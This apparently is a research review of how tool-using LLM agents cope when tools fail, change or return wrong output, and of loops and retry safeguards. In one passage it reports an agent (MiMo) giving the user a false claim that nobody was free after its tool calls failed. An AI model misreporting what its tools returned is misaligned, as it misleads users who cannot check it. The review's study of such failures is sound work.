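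Group A works for the first 15 turns and group B from turn 16 to turn 40. The software then saves the session and continues it in three copies. In the first copy, group A starts working again; in the second, group C works for the first time; and in the third, group B keeps working. The first two copies split in the same way after turn 65 and run until turn 90. Ye repeated the procedure 16 times for each of four models: GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small, fast model. All four ran in Hermes Agent, an open-source harness.

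The three copies have the same history up to the split, so a consistent difference between them must come from the change. An agent can also try all three groups within one turn, so a perfect agent would complete every turn, including the first after a change.

### How to score an agent that calls several tools

Ye's basic measure is the share of lookup calls that go to the working group in each period between boundaries. Ye multiplies these shares to get set-shifting accuracy, which is high only if the agent sends most of its lookup calls to the working group in every period after turn 15. Task completion is the percentage of turns in which the agent calls at least one working lookup tool and all the required supporting tools, and takes no forbidden action. The single-routine rate is the percentage of periods in which the agent uses the same combination of groups in every turn that includes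 a lookup.

These measures can give conflicting results. Suppose the travel agent has a third flight search tool, Cedar, and only Birch works for the first 25 searches and only Cedar for the next 25. One agent calls both Alder and Birch for each search in the first period, and all three tools for each search in the second. Its shares are 1/2 and 1/3, so the product is 0.17, but it finds a flight every time. Another agent makes one call per search. It uses Birch throughout the first period and for the first 20 searches of the second, then switches to Cedar. Its shares are 1 and 0.2, so its product is 0.20. The second agent gets the higher set-shifting accuracy even though it fails 20 of the 50 searches. Its single-routine rate is 50% and the first agent's is 100%, so a fixed routine isn't necessarily bad.

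### What the models did after turn 40

The table shows the share of lookup calls that went to the working group between turns 41 and 65, and the percentage of turns completed.

| Model | Share: A returns | Share: no change | Share: C is new | Completed: A returns | Completed: no change | Completed: C is new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 100% | 98% | 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 75% | 94% | 66% |
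| MiMo V2.5 | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 99% | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 74% | 80% | 39% |

The switch to group C reduced completion by 11 percentage points for GPT-5.5, 28 for DeepSeek, 40 for MiMo and 41 for Gemini, compared with the copies in which nothing changed. Gemini's 39% completion rate after the switch overstates the effect of this one change, because Gemini completed only 80% of turns without it.

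GPT-5.5 had the best completion rate with group C but sent only a quarter of its lookup calls there. It called all three groups in about half of the turns and kept to a single routine in only 9% of periods, far less often than the other three models. Claude Opus 4.8, which Ye tested in six runs, behaved similarly with the new group, completing 99% of turns while sending it 34% of its lookup calls.

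A low share is therefore not a failure in itself. Redundant calls protected GPT-5.5 from a change it could not predict, but they added time, fees and load on the services. That may be reasonable for a flight search, but calling three ticket-buying services at once could leave the customer with three tickets. Redundancy also protects the agent only if it calls the working tool. MiMo regularly called both A and B, which was enough until C became the reliable tool.

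Ye concludes that the current change matters more than its place in the run. The shares support this when B is the group that starts working again, differing by no more than 0.06 between the two routes to that point. But when C first worked after turn 65 instead of turn 40, completion was lower for three of the four models. GPT-5.5 fell to 69%, DeepSeek to 44% and Gemini to 23%, while MiMo rose to 68%. By then, every call to C had failed for 65 turns, which was a good reason for the agents to try it last, but not to skip it when everything else had failed.

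### Old habits and incomplete searches

An agent can miss the new group because it keeps calling the previous one or because it never settled on a working group. To tell these apart, Ye checked whether at least 80% of an agent's lookup calls went to B in the last five turns before the change to C. DeepSeek met this standard in 12 of 16 runs and Gemini in 10. When these agents later failed to call C, they nearly always favoured B, which is the classic perseverative error. GPT-5.5 and MiMo met the standard in only two runs each, so failure to give up B can't generally explain their mistakes.

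Some DeepSeek runs had gone wrong much earlier. In one, the agent had called only group A tools from the start and ignored the change to B as well. At turn 41, two of its A tools failed. It noted that all had failed, took a meeting time from the time-zone tool's reply and drafted the message. It did much the same in every turn up to turn 65.

MiMo made a different mistake in a run that Ye describes. When C became the reliable tool, the agent made roughly twice as many calls, all to A and B. It then took the failures to mean that nobody was free that morning and drafted an email asking for other days. The tools had reported only that the calls failed, but the user would have had no reason to doubt the agent's false claim about people's calendars.

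A clearer error message might prevent such a misreading. Ye tested GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek with a message that described the failed tool as temporarily unavailable but didn't name an alternative. Set-shifting accuracy hardly changed for either model, although GPT-5.5 made fewer redundant calls. The comparison used only four or five runs with the clearer message and didn't include MiMo, so it doesn't show whether the message would have corrected MiMo's mistake. Lv and colleagues found that their RL model recovered much better when the error message named a replacement.

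Two further checks make it less likely that the patterns are an accident of the set-up. In a second harness, with four runs per model, DeepSeek again stayed with its first choice and GPT-5.5 again kept calling the working group along with others. When Ye swapped the roles of the three tool groups for GPT-5.5, whichever group was new still got the smallest share of calls, which suggests that the pattern comes from the groups' history rather than their names or descriptions.

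### A prompt that tells the agent to switch

Ye then added a prompt instruction to reuse the tool that had succeeded most recently, switch to another group as soon as a tool failed, and avoid mixing groups in one turn. The table compares eight runs per model with this instruction against the original 16. Set-shifting accuracy is averaged over all the branches. The last two columns show how often the agent never called C when C was the new working group.

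| Model | Accuracy, normal prompt | Accuracy, with instruction | Missed C, normal prompt | Missed C, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 18% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 | 36% | 0% |
| MiMo V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 34% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 | 61% | 52% |

GPT-5.5's score of 0.86 is close to the practical maximum. Even a perfect agent must make one or two failed calls after each change, so it averages about 0.87 over the branches if it then makes one successful call per turn. But the rise from 0.14 exaggerates the improvement, because the instruction forbids the redundant calls that lower the score. An agent that always made one unnecessary call alongside the right one would have a product of 0.125 over three periods. It could raise this to 1 by dropping the extra calls, without completing any more tasks.

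The fall in missed turns is better evidence that the instruction helped. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek could evidently find a new working group without retraining, but they didn't always do so by default. In one DeepSeek run with the instruction, the agent tried B, A and C in the first turn after the change and then called only C. MiMo and Gemini had the same information but barely improved. Ye notes that the two models that responded also score higher on a general capability index. With only four models, this could easily be a coincidence.

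Tool descriptions also affected how widely the agents searched. In two other settings, Ye described the same tool groups either as complementary sources or as competing providers of the same information. Agents used fewer groups per turn in 53 of 64 matched pairs when the groups were described as competitors. GPT-5.5 went from using all five storage services to using about one, and its set-shifting accuracy rose from zero to 0.28. Gemini cut back almost as much but settled on a service that didn't work.

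Immediate switching suits this test because each tool either always works or always fails, so one failure is conclusive. Suppose instead that Alder succeeds in 90% of searches and Birch in 60%, and the agent makes one call per search, changing tools after every failure. It would use Alder for 80% of searches and succeed in 84% overall, compared with 90% if it had stayed with Alder. If Alder's rate then fell to 30%, the same rule would succeed in 49% of searches, which is better than the 30% from staying with Alder but worse than the 60% from moving permanently to Birch. Ye, the study's author, suggests testing tools that fail at random next. Until someone runs such a test, the success of this instruction is little evidence of how it would work with tools that merely become less reliable.

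### Changes in cost and in the wider environment

A tool can also become a poor choice because its price rises. *CostBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents notice this while planning parts of a trip. The agent can pay for a task's steps one at a time or use combined tools that perform several at once. A combined tool may cost slightly more or less than its parts, and the agent must find the cheapest route. Partway through, the researchers change the costs or remove some combined tools without notice, or send a message that bans a tool or changes the user's preferences. The environment's replies include costs, so an attentive agent can discover a price change.

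With five-step tasks and no disruptions, GPT-5 followed the cheapest route exactly in 95.5% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 83.7%. An unannounced cost change reduced these figures by about 20 and almost 40 percentage points, respectively. An announced ban reduced them by only about 5 to 10 points, even though bans required more replanning. On a scale from 0 to 1, the cheapest route changed by an average of 0.54 after a ban and 0.38 after a cost change. The researchers infer that the agents had trouble detecting the cost changes.

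That explanation is plausible, but a ban also requires the agent only to avoid one tool, while a cost change requires it to add up the prices of all the routes again. This is hard even when nothing is hidden. On eight-step tasks without any disruption, GPT-5 found the cheapest route only 74.8% of the time. Testing the same cost change with and without an announcement would separate failures to notice the change from failures to recalculate.

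As with set-shifting accuracy, a model can get a lower score here and still finish the task. GPT-5 reached the correct answer in 91.6% of those undisturbed eight-step tasks, so in many cases it just paid too much. Removing combined tools had no consistent effect, perhaps because fewer tools left fewer routes to compare. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) changed the conditions of a simple game rather than a set of tools. The agent had to collect three keys on a grid and leave through a door, but it could see only the squares around it. Conditions such as the reliability of its movements changed every 25 steps, and the game moved the agent to another square every 50. After 100 steps, the agent's actions became less reliable or more costly. A log recorded notable events, including shifts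 in the environment, so these changes weren't entirely unannounced.

No model won more than half of its games. GPT-5.2 won 48% on the smallest grid and 26% on the largest, and Gemini 3 Pro won 50% and 38%. These games also had hidden rules and unreliable observations, so the low scores don't measure adaptation alone. GPT-5.2's successful games on the smallest grid averaged 35 steps, so many ended before most of the scheduled changes. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka tested some disruptions separately, but with only five games for each setting. In one test, GPT-5.2 did best when the game moved it every ten steps, perhaps because it saw more of the grid that way. The study shows that agents struggle when many things are uncertain at once, but it is much weaker evidence about how they respond when a tool they rely on stops working.

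### Tools that return plausible but wrong output

In the set-shifting test, a broken tool always reports a failure, so the test doesn't cover silent errors, such as a tool returning yesterday's fares. Sun and colleagues examined silent tool errors and recovery from them in *Tools Fail* (2024), which Pezeshkpour and Hruschka cite.

*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on altered versions of three kinds of existing benchmark, two with simulated conversations and one with search questions. Some tool calls failed outright, while others returned incomplete, false, misleading or irrelevant information. In the main test, tools were noisy throughout the task, so the results measure how well models tolerate unreliable tools, not how well they adapt to a change.

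Almost every model did worse. On one of the conversational benchmarks, tool noise reduced GPT-5.2's success rate from 81% to 61% and that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning from 73% to 57%. Wang and colleagues report an average fall of 20.8%, which apparently is relative to the original score and includes the effect of noise in users' messages. The researchers tuned the instructions for generating noise to lower a strong model's performance as much as possible while keeping the task solvable, so these figures don't estimate losses in ordinary use.

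Outright failures did the most harm of all the types of noise, but silent errors may still be more dangerous. The benchmark requires tasks to stay solvable, which limits how damaging a false reply can be. It excludes, for example, a test in which a tool returns a wrong fare and nothing contradicts it, because no agent could pass. The success rate also treats an outright failure and an accepted wrong fare alike, even though an agent can tell the user only about the failure.

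Wang and colleagues also found that models with extended reasoning often treated false information as important and constructed elaborate explanations for it. They suggest that training on carefully cleaned data makes this more likely, but they didn't test this by training models on different data. In a separate test, they introduced noise at only one stage of the task. Most models performed worse when the noise came in the middle than when it came at the beginning or end. Noise in the middle is closer to what happens when a tool breaks during use. One possible reason for the worse performance is that the agent by then has enough context to act confidently on the tool's next reply, but the middle steps may also matter more to the task.

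Redundant calls can help an agent detect such errors if it compares the replies. Suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar each return the wrong fare 10% of the time, independently, and never make the same mistake. At least two will return the correct fare in 97.2% of searches, so an agent that accepts a fare only when at least two tools agree on it can answer correctly that often, compared with 90% from a single tool. In the other 2.8% of searches, no two tools agree, so the agent knows not to trust any of them. This protection disappears if the tools share a supplier, because they may then return the same outdated fare. Ye's test doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 makes such comparisons, because the broken tools in it never return a fare-like answer that could conflict with the right one.

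### Whether models look for something better

A failed call gives an agent a reason to try another tool, but a silent improvement in Birch does not. GPT-5.5 tends to call several groups, so it would have some chance of noticing the improvement. Ye's instruction to always reuse the last successful tool would remove that chance, because the agent would not try the others until that tool failed. A prompt that helps when tools break could therefore keep an agent on a worse tool when another improves.

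Researchers have mostly used bandit problems to study how language models explore. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave models five buttons. One button gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%, and these odds never changed. In half of the runs with a basic prompt, GPT-4 never pressed the best button in the last 50 of 100 rounds, which the researchers call a suffix failure.

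Only one of the many combinations of model and prompt tested explored reliably. It gave GPT-4 a hint to explore, an instruction to reason step by step, and a summary of how often it had pressed each button and the average result. In a longer test of 200 rounds, 3% of runs with the summary had suffix failures, compared with 12% of runs with the raw history. A harness could keep a similar tally for each tool, whereas the agents in Ye's test had to work from the full record of the session.

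Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested models that are now old, but later studies report related problems. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) reviews this work and reports that models that reason before they answer behave more like humans on simple bandits but still struggle to explore more complex environments. *Failing to Explore* (2026) found that simple programs beat language models on a range of search tasks. In one task, the models often found a fairly good solution early and spent most of their remaining attempts close to it.

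Names can also discourage exploration. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) had three models choose among three options with average rewards of 75, 50 and 25. They measured regret from 0 (always choosing the best option) to 1 (always choosing the worst). With random strings as names and no noise in the rewards, Qwen3-32B had a regret of 0.16, about the same as a standard bandit algorithm. Its regret was zero when the options were correctly named "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest". It rose to 0.79 when the researchers swapped the names of the best and worst options, although trying each option once would have shown which was best. With the swapped names, OLMo 3.1 32B also reached 0.79, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reached 0.27.

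A tool's name can mislead an agent in the same way if the tool was once the best and no longer is. Ye chose neutral names and descriptions to keep this influence out of the set-shifting test. Agents may therefore find it harder to stop using a failing tool in practice, where developers give tools attractive names. However, Austin and colleagues misnamed the options from the start, so their results don't show how a model responds when an accurate name becomes misleading.

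Training on tasks can make exploration worse. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) let agents move freely around simulated environments before giving them a task, and measured the share of important places, objects and states they discovered. Reinforcement learning on tasks reduced the average share for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, from 28.5% to 18.8%. This supports the argument by Ni and colleagues that common training methods can weaken exploration, although the environments did not include changing tools.

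An agent can also waste calls on checking, so more exploration isn't always the answer. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five models a fixed number of noisy laboratory measurements to divide between new candidates and repeated tests of promising ones. Three models used most of the measurements on repeated tests, while another relied too readily on single readings in one setting. The models that tested too often had run short of new candidates they considered worth trying. Giving them a list of untried candidates reduced their repeated tests, and on real protein data it helped two of them make much better final choices. A list of untried tools might have helped the MiMo agent that kept cycling through groups A and B.

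## Feedback loops within a single task

When a tool call fails, the harness normally adds the call and the error message to the history that the model reads next. If the travel agent calls Alder with the outdated argument `date` and then repeats the call, the history contains two copies of the call and two errors, and the model's third choice depends on all four entries. Each choice changes the input to the next, so a feedback loop can form.

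The record of a failure affects the next call in two ways. The information in the error message, for instance that Alder no longer accepts `date`, should make the same call less likely. But the record also includes the failed call word for word, and language models tend to repeat text that is already in their context.

### Separating the failed call from the error message

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured both effects in small models. The basic quantity is the change in the log-probability of a particular wrong call a once the history h includes its failure:

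total change = log π(a | h + a + error) − log π(a | h)

If the change is positive, recording the failure made the model more likely to write the same wrong call again. To separate the two effects, Gumaan also tested a history in which the tool's reply is neutral, such as "Call recorded." The total is then the sum of two parts:

effect of the call = log π(a | h + a + neutral reply) − log π(a | h)

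effect of the error = log π(a | h + a + error) − log π(a | h + a + neutral reply)

The tests used six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, from the SmolLM2, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families. Most of the tasks were set in a simulated office with 12 tools for files, contacts, calendars and similar work. Gumaan created the incorrect calls by altering correct ones, for example by leaving out an argument or changing `find_contact` to `find_contacts`, so every model faced the same kinds of mistake.

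Recording the failure made the wrong call more likely in all six models. For SmolLM2-135M, the smallest, the recorded call raised the wrong call's log-probability by 21.7, and the error message added another 2.2. The total increase averaged 17.4 across the six models, and the call accounted for 83% of it. The increase was about 1.03 per token, which makes each token of the wrong call roughly 2.8 times as probable. When Gumaan compared only four candidates (the failed call, the correct one and two other wrong ones), the failed call's share of the probability rose from 6% to 54%. The correct call also became more probable because it shares most of its text with the failed one, but the increase was much smaller.

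In tests on two of the models, the content of the error message had little effect on whether the model repeated the failed call. A longer message that named the right argument had no measurable effect on the probability of a repeat, and a message that quoted the failed call raised it slightly. A second identical failure raised the log-probability of a repeat by a further 3.3.

A higher probability doesn't always lead to a repeated call. With greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most probable next token, the models produced an exact copy of the failed call in 19% of cases after the failure and in none before it. This average comes almost entirely from the three SmolLM2 models, which repeated the call in 27% to 43% of cases. Qwen2.5-0.5B repeated it in 3%, and the Qwen3 and Llama models never did.

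Gumaan repeated the measurement with three of the models on program repair, where the failed action was a short Python function with one fault and the error came from the Python interpreter. The functions were much longer than the tool calls, but the increase per token was again about 1. The error message slightly discouraged the models from repeating the faulty program, but the effect of the program's own text was typically about 60 times as large. In the office tasks, the error messages slightly encouraged the models to repeat the call, perhaps because they repeat the names of the tool and argument.

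These results suggest removing the failed text but keeping the diagnosis. When the harness replaced the failed call with a short description of the error, such as "an argument was badly formatted", 76% of the increase disappeared in the office tasks, and in program repair the faulty program became less likely than it had been before the failure.

The effect also shrank as model size increased within each family, for example from 23.9 in SmolLM2-135M to 13.9 in SmolLM2-1.7B. A line fitted to the results for all six models reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model can put that point anywhere between 20 and 79 billion, and Gumaan rejects it as a forecast. The study therefore doesn't show whether large models have this problem.

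### Repetition when the agent chooses its own calls

In a further test, Qwen2.5-0.5B worked freely on 24 office tasks, using greedy decoding and at most six steps per task. The table compares six ways of handling a failed call. The third column shows the share of failed actions that exactly repeated an earlier failure in the same attempt. The last column shows the share of attempts that reached the step limit after repeating an action.

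| Treatment of the failed call | Tasks solved | Repeated failures | Ended in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept with its error | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Kept, with an instruction not to repeat it | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Replaced by a description | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Deleted with its error | 33% | 80% | 67% |
| Kept, but the harness blocks exact repeats | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Replaced by a description, and exact repeats blocked | 33% | 7% | 4% |

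Deleting the failed call and its error caused the most repetition. The deletion restores the history that led to the mistake, and with greedy decoding the same history always produces the same call. This result may not hold for agents that sample their output, since they might make a different call on the second attempt.

Replacing the call with a description halved the repeated failures, but the agent solved eight tasks instead of ten. Part of the reason it didn't solve more is that 18% of this small model's actions were prose where the harness required a tool call, and changing the record of failures doesn't correct that. Gumaan writes at one point that this remedy raised the success rate, which contradicts the reported results.

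The instruction not to repeat a failed call helped the agent solve four more tasks. Gumaan concludes that the instruction doesn't fix repetition, because it barely changed the probability of the failed call in the earlier measurements. The free test is too imprecise to confirm or refute this, since its margin of error extends from a large fall in repetition to a moderate rise. Larger models may also respond better to instructions, as GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did when Ye told them to switch tools after a failure.

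The office tools never changed, so any link between a tool change and this loop is an inference. The closest case in the data is a call to a tool name that doesn't exist, where recording the failure raised the log-probability of the same call by 9.8 to 18.6, depending on the model. The problem could be worse after a real renaming, because training has made the outdated call to Alder likely, whereas the models were initially unlikely to write most of Gumaan's damaged calls. The model would make the first failed call out of habit, and the copy in the history would then make it even more likely to repeat that call.

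Chen and colleagues' static Llama3-8B fits this account, since most of its sampled failures were repeated calls to a withdrawn tool. But the ToolEVO version rarely failed this way, even though its history also contained failed calls. Training can therefore teach a model of that size to act on the error despite any pull towards repetition.

### Departures from the usual path

An agent can also get stuck without repeating a call exactly, by moving further from the steps that usually solve the task. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, looked for this pattern in about 7,000 recorded attempts from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models each tried 108 realistic tasks three times. For each task, Lee defined the usual path as the set of tools, regardless of call order, that appear in more than half of the successful attempts by models from other families. An attempt's adherence to this path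 is the number of tools it shares with the usual set divided by the number of distinct tools in either, so identical sets score 1.

Lee focused on 515 model-task pairs in which the model both succeeded and failed at least once. Since the model and the task are the same within each pair, neither a weaker model nor a harder task can explain why one attempt failed. In the 488 pairs with enough data, adherence averaged 0.06 higher in the successful attempts.

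Unusual calls also tended to follow one another. The baseline chance that a call used a tool outside the usual set was 18.1%, and it was 22.7 percentage points higher if the previous call had also used one. For example, two attempts by GLM-4.6 to create a GitHub milestone began with the same five calls. One finished the task on the sixth call. The other fetched a web page instead, made 32 more calls outside the usual set, and never wrote the required file.

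Lee describes this as a causal mechanism in which each departure makes the next more likely and the accumulated departures lead to failure. The comparison within pairs is a strength, but it doesn't establish either part of that claim. Random sampling determines everything about an attempt, including which files the agent reads and how it interprets them. Misreading a file at step four, for example, could cause both the later detour and the failure. Lee acknowledges that the data can't rule out such an unobserved cause.

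Unusual calls can also cluster for harmless reasons. An agent's single decision to read five web pages may lead to five unusual calls in a row. Lee's calculation adjusts for attempts that use more unusual tools overall, but not for phases like this within an attempt. Clustering was only slightly weaker in successful attempts (20.7 points) than in failed ones (24.7 points), so it often did no lasting harm.

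Failure can also lower adherence. The usual set for the GitHub task contains one tool that fetches data, one that writes the file and one that reports completion. An agent that fetches the data and then gives up has used one of the three tools, so its adherence is 0.33 even though it made no unusual call. This could help explain why the gap between successful and failed attempts is largest at the end. The gap was 0.012 at the halfway point and 0.015 at three quarters, where it first reached statistical significance. These figures are too close to show when the attempts began to diverge, although Lee takes the lack of a significant gap at the halfway point as evidence of gradual drift.

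Lee also estimates that restarting the one-third of attempts with the lowest adherence when they are three quarters complete would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. Nobody has tested this. The estimate assumes that restarted attempts would match the adherence of successful ones and that higher adherence would cause more success. To test the causal claim directly, Lee proposes copying an attempt partway through, redirecting one copy and leaving the other alone.

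Every attempt at a task had the same set of tools, so Lee's data can't show what happens when a tool changes. An unexpected reply from Alder might cause the first detour. The agent might open Alder's website to check the reply, follow a link there, and gradually fill its context with material that has little to do with the flight. A change can also make the usual path wrong. If Alder has closed, the agent should call Birch, but a monitor built from old successful attempts would count that call as a departure and might restart an attempt that was going well.

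### Loops without limits in agent code

The program around the model can also keep a loop going, whatever the model has learned. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched for such loops in 6,549 public Python projects that use one of eight common agent frameworks, which are libraries for building harnesses. Their tool, IAL-Scan, reads the code without running it and works in four steps:

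1. It translates each project into a common list of model calls, tool calls, loops, stored messages and limits.
2. It connects these into a graph, including links that a framework creates behind the scenes, such as passing a tool's result back to the model.
3. It finds closed paths in the graph that can repeatedly make costly calls or add to the stored messages, and checks whether an effective limit covers each whole path.
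4. It asks GPT-5.5 to discard candidates that are clearly harmless.

The first three steps produced 340 candidates in 264 projects, and GPT-5.5 reduced these to 74. Two of the researchers then reviewed each candidate independently and confirmed 68 loops in 47 projects. The other six candidates had limits that were hard to recognise from the code. Of the confirmed loops, 17 retried after a failure, 16 kept making tool calls and 14 were conversations between several agents with no limit on turns. The remaining 21 were mostly workflows that returned to an earlier step or messages that re-entered the agent.

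The 47 projects are about 0.7% of those searched. This figure undercounts flawed projects because IAL-Scan misses some loops. A review of alerts from two other methods found seven more. The figure also doesn't measure how many agents get stuck in use. Most users of a flawed project may never trigger the flaw, since a loop without a fixed limit can still end normally. In one project, the program keeps calling the model while the model requests tools, and stops when the model gives an answer. Hou and colleagues didn't run an agent and record a loop that failed to end, so the costs and service failures they list are possible consequences. They do cite developers' reports of agents that looped in practice, but they don't connect these reports to the 68 loops.

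A tool change could keep such a loop running. In 28 of the 68 cases, a tool's results determined whether the program tried again. Suppose the travel agent's program repeats a search until it can read the price as a number. If Alder starts to return "€89" instead of 89, every search succeeds but the program rejects every result. The loop could work for years and then become endless when the format changes. In a conversation between agents, one agent could keep returning Alder's results to another for correction, although neither can fix them. These examples are inferences from the structure of the code, since the study involved no running tools.

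### Step limits and loop detectors

A step limit caps the resources a loop can use. The main frameworks offer one, but it has to cover the whole loop. If one agent may make ten calls and a second agent can restart it indefinitely, the total number of calls has no limit. Hou and colleagues recommend that frameworks set default limits across the entire path and also restrict the growth of stored messages.

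A step limit doesn't help the agent choose a better tool. If the limit is six steps, a travel agent that calls Alder five times has one call left for Birch and none to recover if that call fails. Raising the limit gives a stuck agent more chances to repeat itself, but lowering it may stop an agent that was about to recover.

A loop detector can intervene earlier by counting repeated calls. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) tests agents at the third repetition of an action, on the grounds that people would normally have changed their approach by then. But a simple count can miss repeats that vary slightly. When Gumaan blocked exact repeats, the model in one attempt repeated the same faulty call with pieces of the error message added as an extra argument, so every call was new but none fixed the problem.

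Some calls are also worth retrying. If Alder times out on one search in five, independently each time, a single retry raises the chance of a reply from 80% to 96%. A detector that forbids all repetition would lose this gain. Lee found that agents called the same tool again after about 47% of errors, whether or not the attempt eventually succeeded, so a retry alone is a poor sign that an agent is failing.

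Models larger than Gumaan's can retry too rarely. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested six open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters on errors that were likely to clear up on their own, where the right response was to repeat the call. Five of the six did so in at most 37% of cases, and one of those five never did. A safeguard that only suppresses repetition could make such models worse.

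When a call has an effect outside the conversation, the harness must determine whether the call really failed before retrying it. A payment may go through even though the reply times out, and a retry would then charge the customer twice. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes that the harness check whether the intended result already exists and retry only if it doesn't.

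### Removing failed calls from the history

Researchers disagree about whether to remove failed calls before the next attempt. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, argues that it always helps. In Yang's model, the first attempt at a task succeeds with probability p₀, and every later attempt succeeds with a lower probability p₁ because the failed attempt is still in the context. The chance of success within K attempts is

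p₀ + (1 − p₀) · [1 − (1 − p₁)^(K − 1)]

Yang applied this to a coding agent that solved 76.1% of tasks in one attempt and 81.2% within three. Three independent attempts would have solved 98.6%. The formula matches the actual result if p₁ is 0.113, which Yang takes as evidence that earlier failures damaged later attempts.

The close match proves little, because Yang chose p₁ to fit that one result. The tasks left after a first failure are also harder on average, so later attempts would succeed less often even with a clean context. Two other coding agents in the paper started afresh on each attempt but fell far short of the rate predicted for independent attempts. One solved 33.2% of tasks in one attempt and 49.5% within five, against a predicted 86.7%. Yang attributes their shortfall to task difficulty but doesn't separate the effect of difficulty from that of failed attempts left in the context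 in the main example. The proof that clearing the context always helps also depends on a clean attempt succeeding with the original probability p₀, which is false for an agent that makes the same mistake whenever it sees the same history.

Woo and colleagues tested several ways of presenting failures to 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. When they removed the failed call and its error and left only a note about them, Llama models made serious mistakes about when to stop. Keeping the original record and adding the note as a new user message avoided this problem, though it wasn't the best choice for every model. The note contained the failed call and an instruction to retry it, correct it or stop. On ToolMaze, a benchmark of tool failures, this method raised success after visible errors by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for those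 with 32 to 70 billion. On 24 tasks from another benchmark that included both silent and visible errors, it had no measurable benefit.

The added note contained the failed call's name and arguments, which Gumaan's results suggest would encourage repetition in very small models. The larger models still benefited overall, perhaps because the note gave them explicit advice. That advice depends on the software identifying the type of error correctly. If Alder has closed permanently but its server reports a temporary fault, the note would tell the agent to keep trying Alder. If the harness deletes the failed calls to prevent copying, it also deletes the evidence that Alder has failed several times, which the agent needs in order to switch to Birch.

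## Feedback loops across tasks, retraining and shared services

When a task ends, the harness usually clears the context, which stops any loop of repeated calls inside it. But the agent may have dropped a tool, saved a note or produced a recording that will train its successor, and its calls may have slowed a server that other agents use. These effects remain after the task and influence later choices, so feedback loops can also run from one task to the next.

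The table lists four such loops. "Derived" marks a conclusion from arithmetic or from how the software works, as opposed to observations of agents.

| Loop | What earlier choices alter | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Selective sampling | Which tools the agent has recent results for | Observed in people and firms; derived for agents that drop tools between tasks |
| Memory | The examples and rules that the agent reads | Observed in tool-using agents, but with unchanging tools |
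| Retraining | The data that trains the next set of weights | Derived for retraining on logs; partly observed in reinforcement learning |
| Shared load | How well a tool works for all its users | Observed in other computer systems; derived for agents |

### Tools that an agent stops trying

Suppose the travel agent keeps a list of usable tools and drops a tool for good after two failures in a row. Alder succeeds in 80% of searches, independently each time. Let E be the expected number of further calls before the agent drops Alder, and let F be the same number just after a single failure. Then

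E = 1 + 0.8E + 0.2F

F = 1 + 0.8E

which gives E = 30. Half of all agents with this rule would drop Alder by their 21st call and 97% by their 100th, although nothing about Alder had changed. If the agent then relies on Birch, which succeeds in 60% of searches, it loses one success in every five searches from then on. Waiting for a third failure in a row would raise the average from 30 calls to 155, which only postpones the loss.

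Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. They argued that this kind of learning is biased against options that at first look worse than they are, especially risky and new ones. An agent that overrates a tool keeps using it and discovers the mistake, but an agent that underrates a tool stops using it and gets no more evidence. A real outage has the same effect as bad luck. Alder may recover within an hour, but an agent that no longer calls it can't find out.

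The bias remains even if the agent keeps using a disappointing tool but calls it less often. Denrell (2024) proved this for a broad class of learning rules in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*. Suppose a new tool has a true success rate of 80%. The travel agent tries it twice, then calls it ten more times if both calls succeeded and once more otherwise. Both early calls succeed 64% of the time, and the agent then records an average success rate of 83%. With one early success it records an average of 60%, and with none, 27%. The average over all agents is 73.6%, because a bad start is followed by too few calls to dilute it. Denrell also shows that learners using Bayes' rule are right on average, but that in a standard case most of them still end up with too low an estimate.

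Denrell cites supporting evidence from people: experiments on risk taking, research on how they judge others' trustworthiness, and field data on company executives. The evidence about agents is less direct. In Ye's set-shifting test, DeepSeek V4 Pro completed fewer turns after a previously failing group of tools recovered than when nothing changed. That fits the hot stove effect, but the agent also had to notice that its current tools had stopped working, so the test doesn't isolate a reluctance to return to the recovered tools.

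An expiry date on the ban would break the loop, though the length of the ban matters. Suppose the harness bans Alder for 50 searches and then clears its failure record. If Alder has closed permanently, two calls fail in every 52 searches. But if Alder still succeeds 80% of the time, the agent alternates between about 30 searches with it and 50 without, so it uses the better tool only 37.5% of the time. Results from other agents, or scheduled test calls by the harness, would provide evidence of recovery without risking a user's task. Denrell and March found that slower or less precise learning also reduces the bias, but makes the learner stay longer with options that really are poor.

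### Memories that pass errors on

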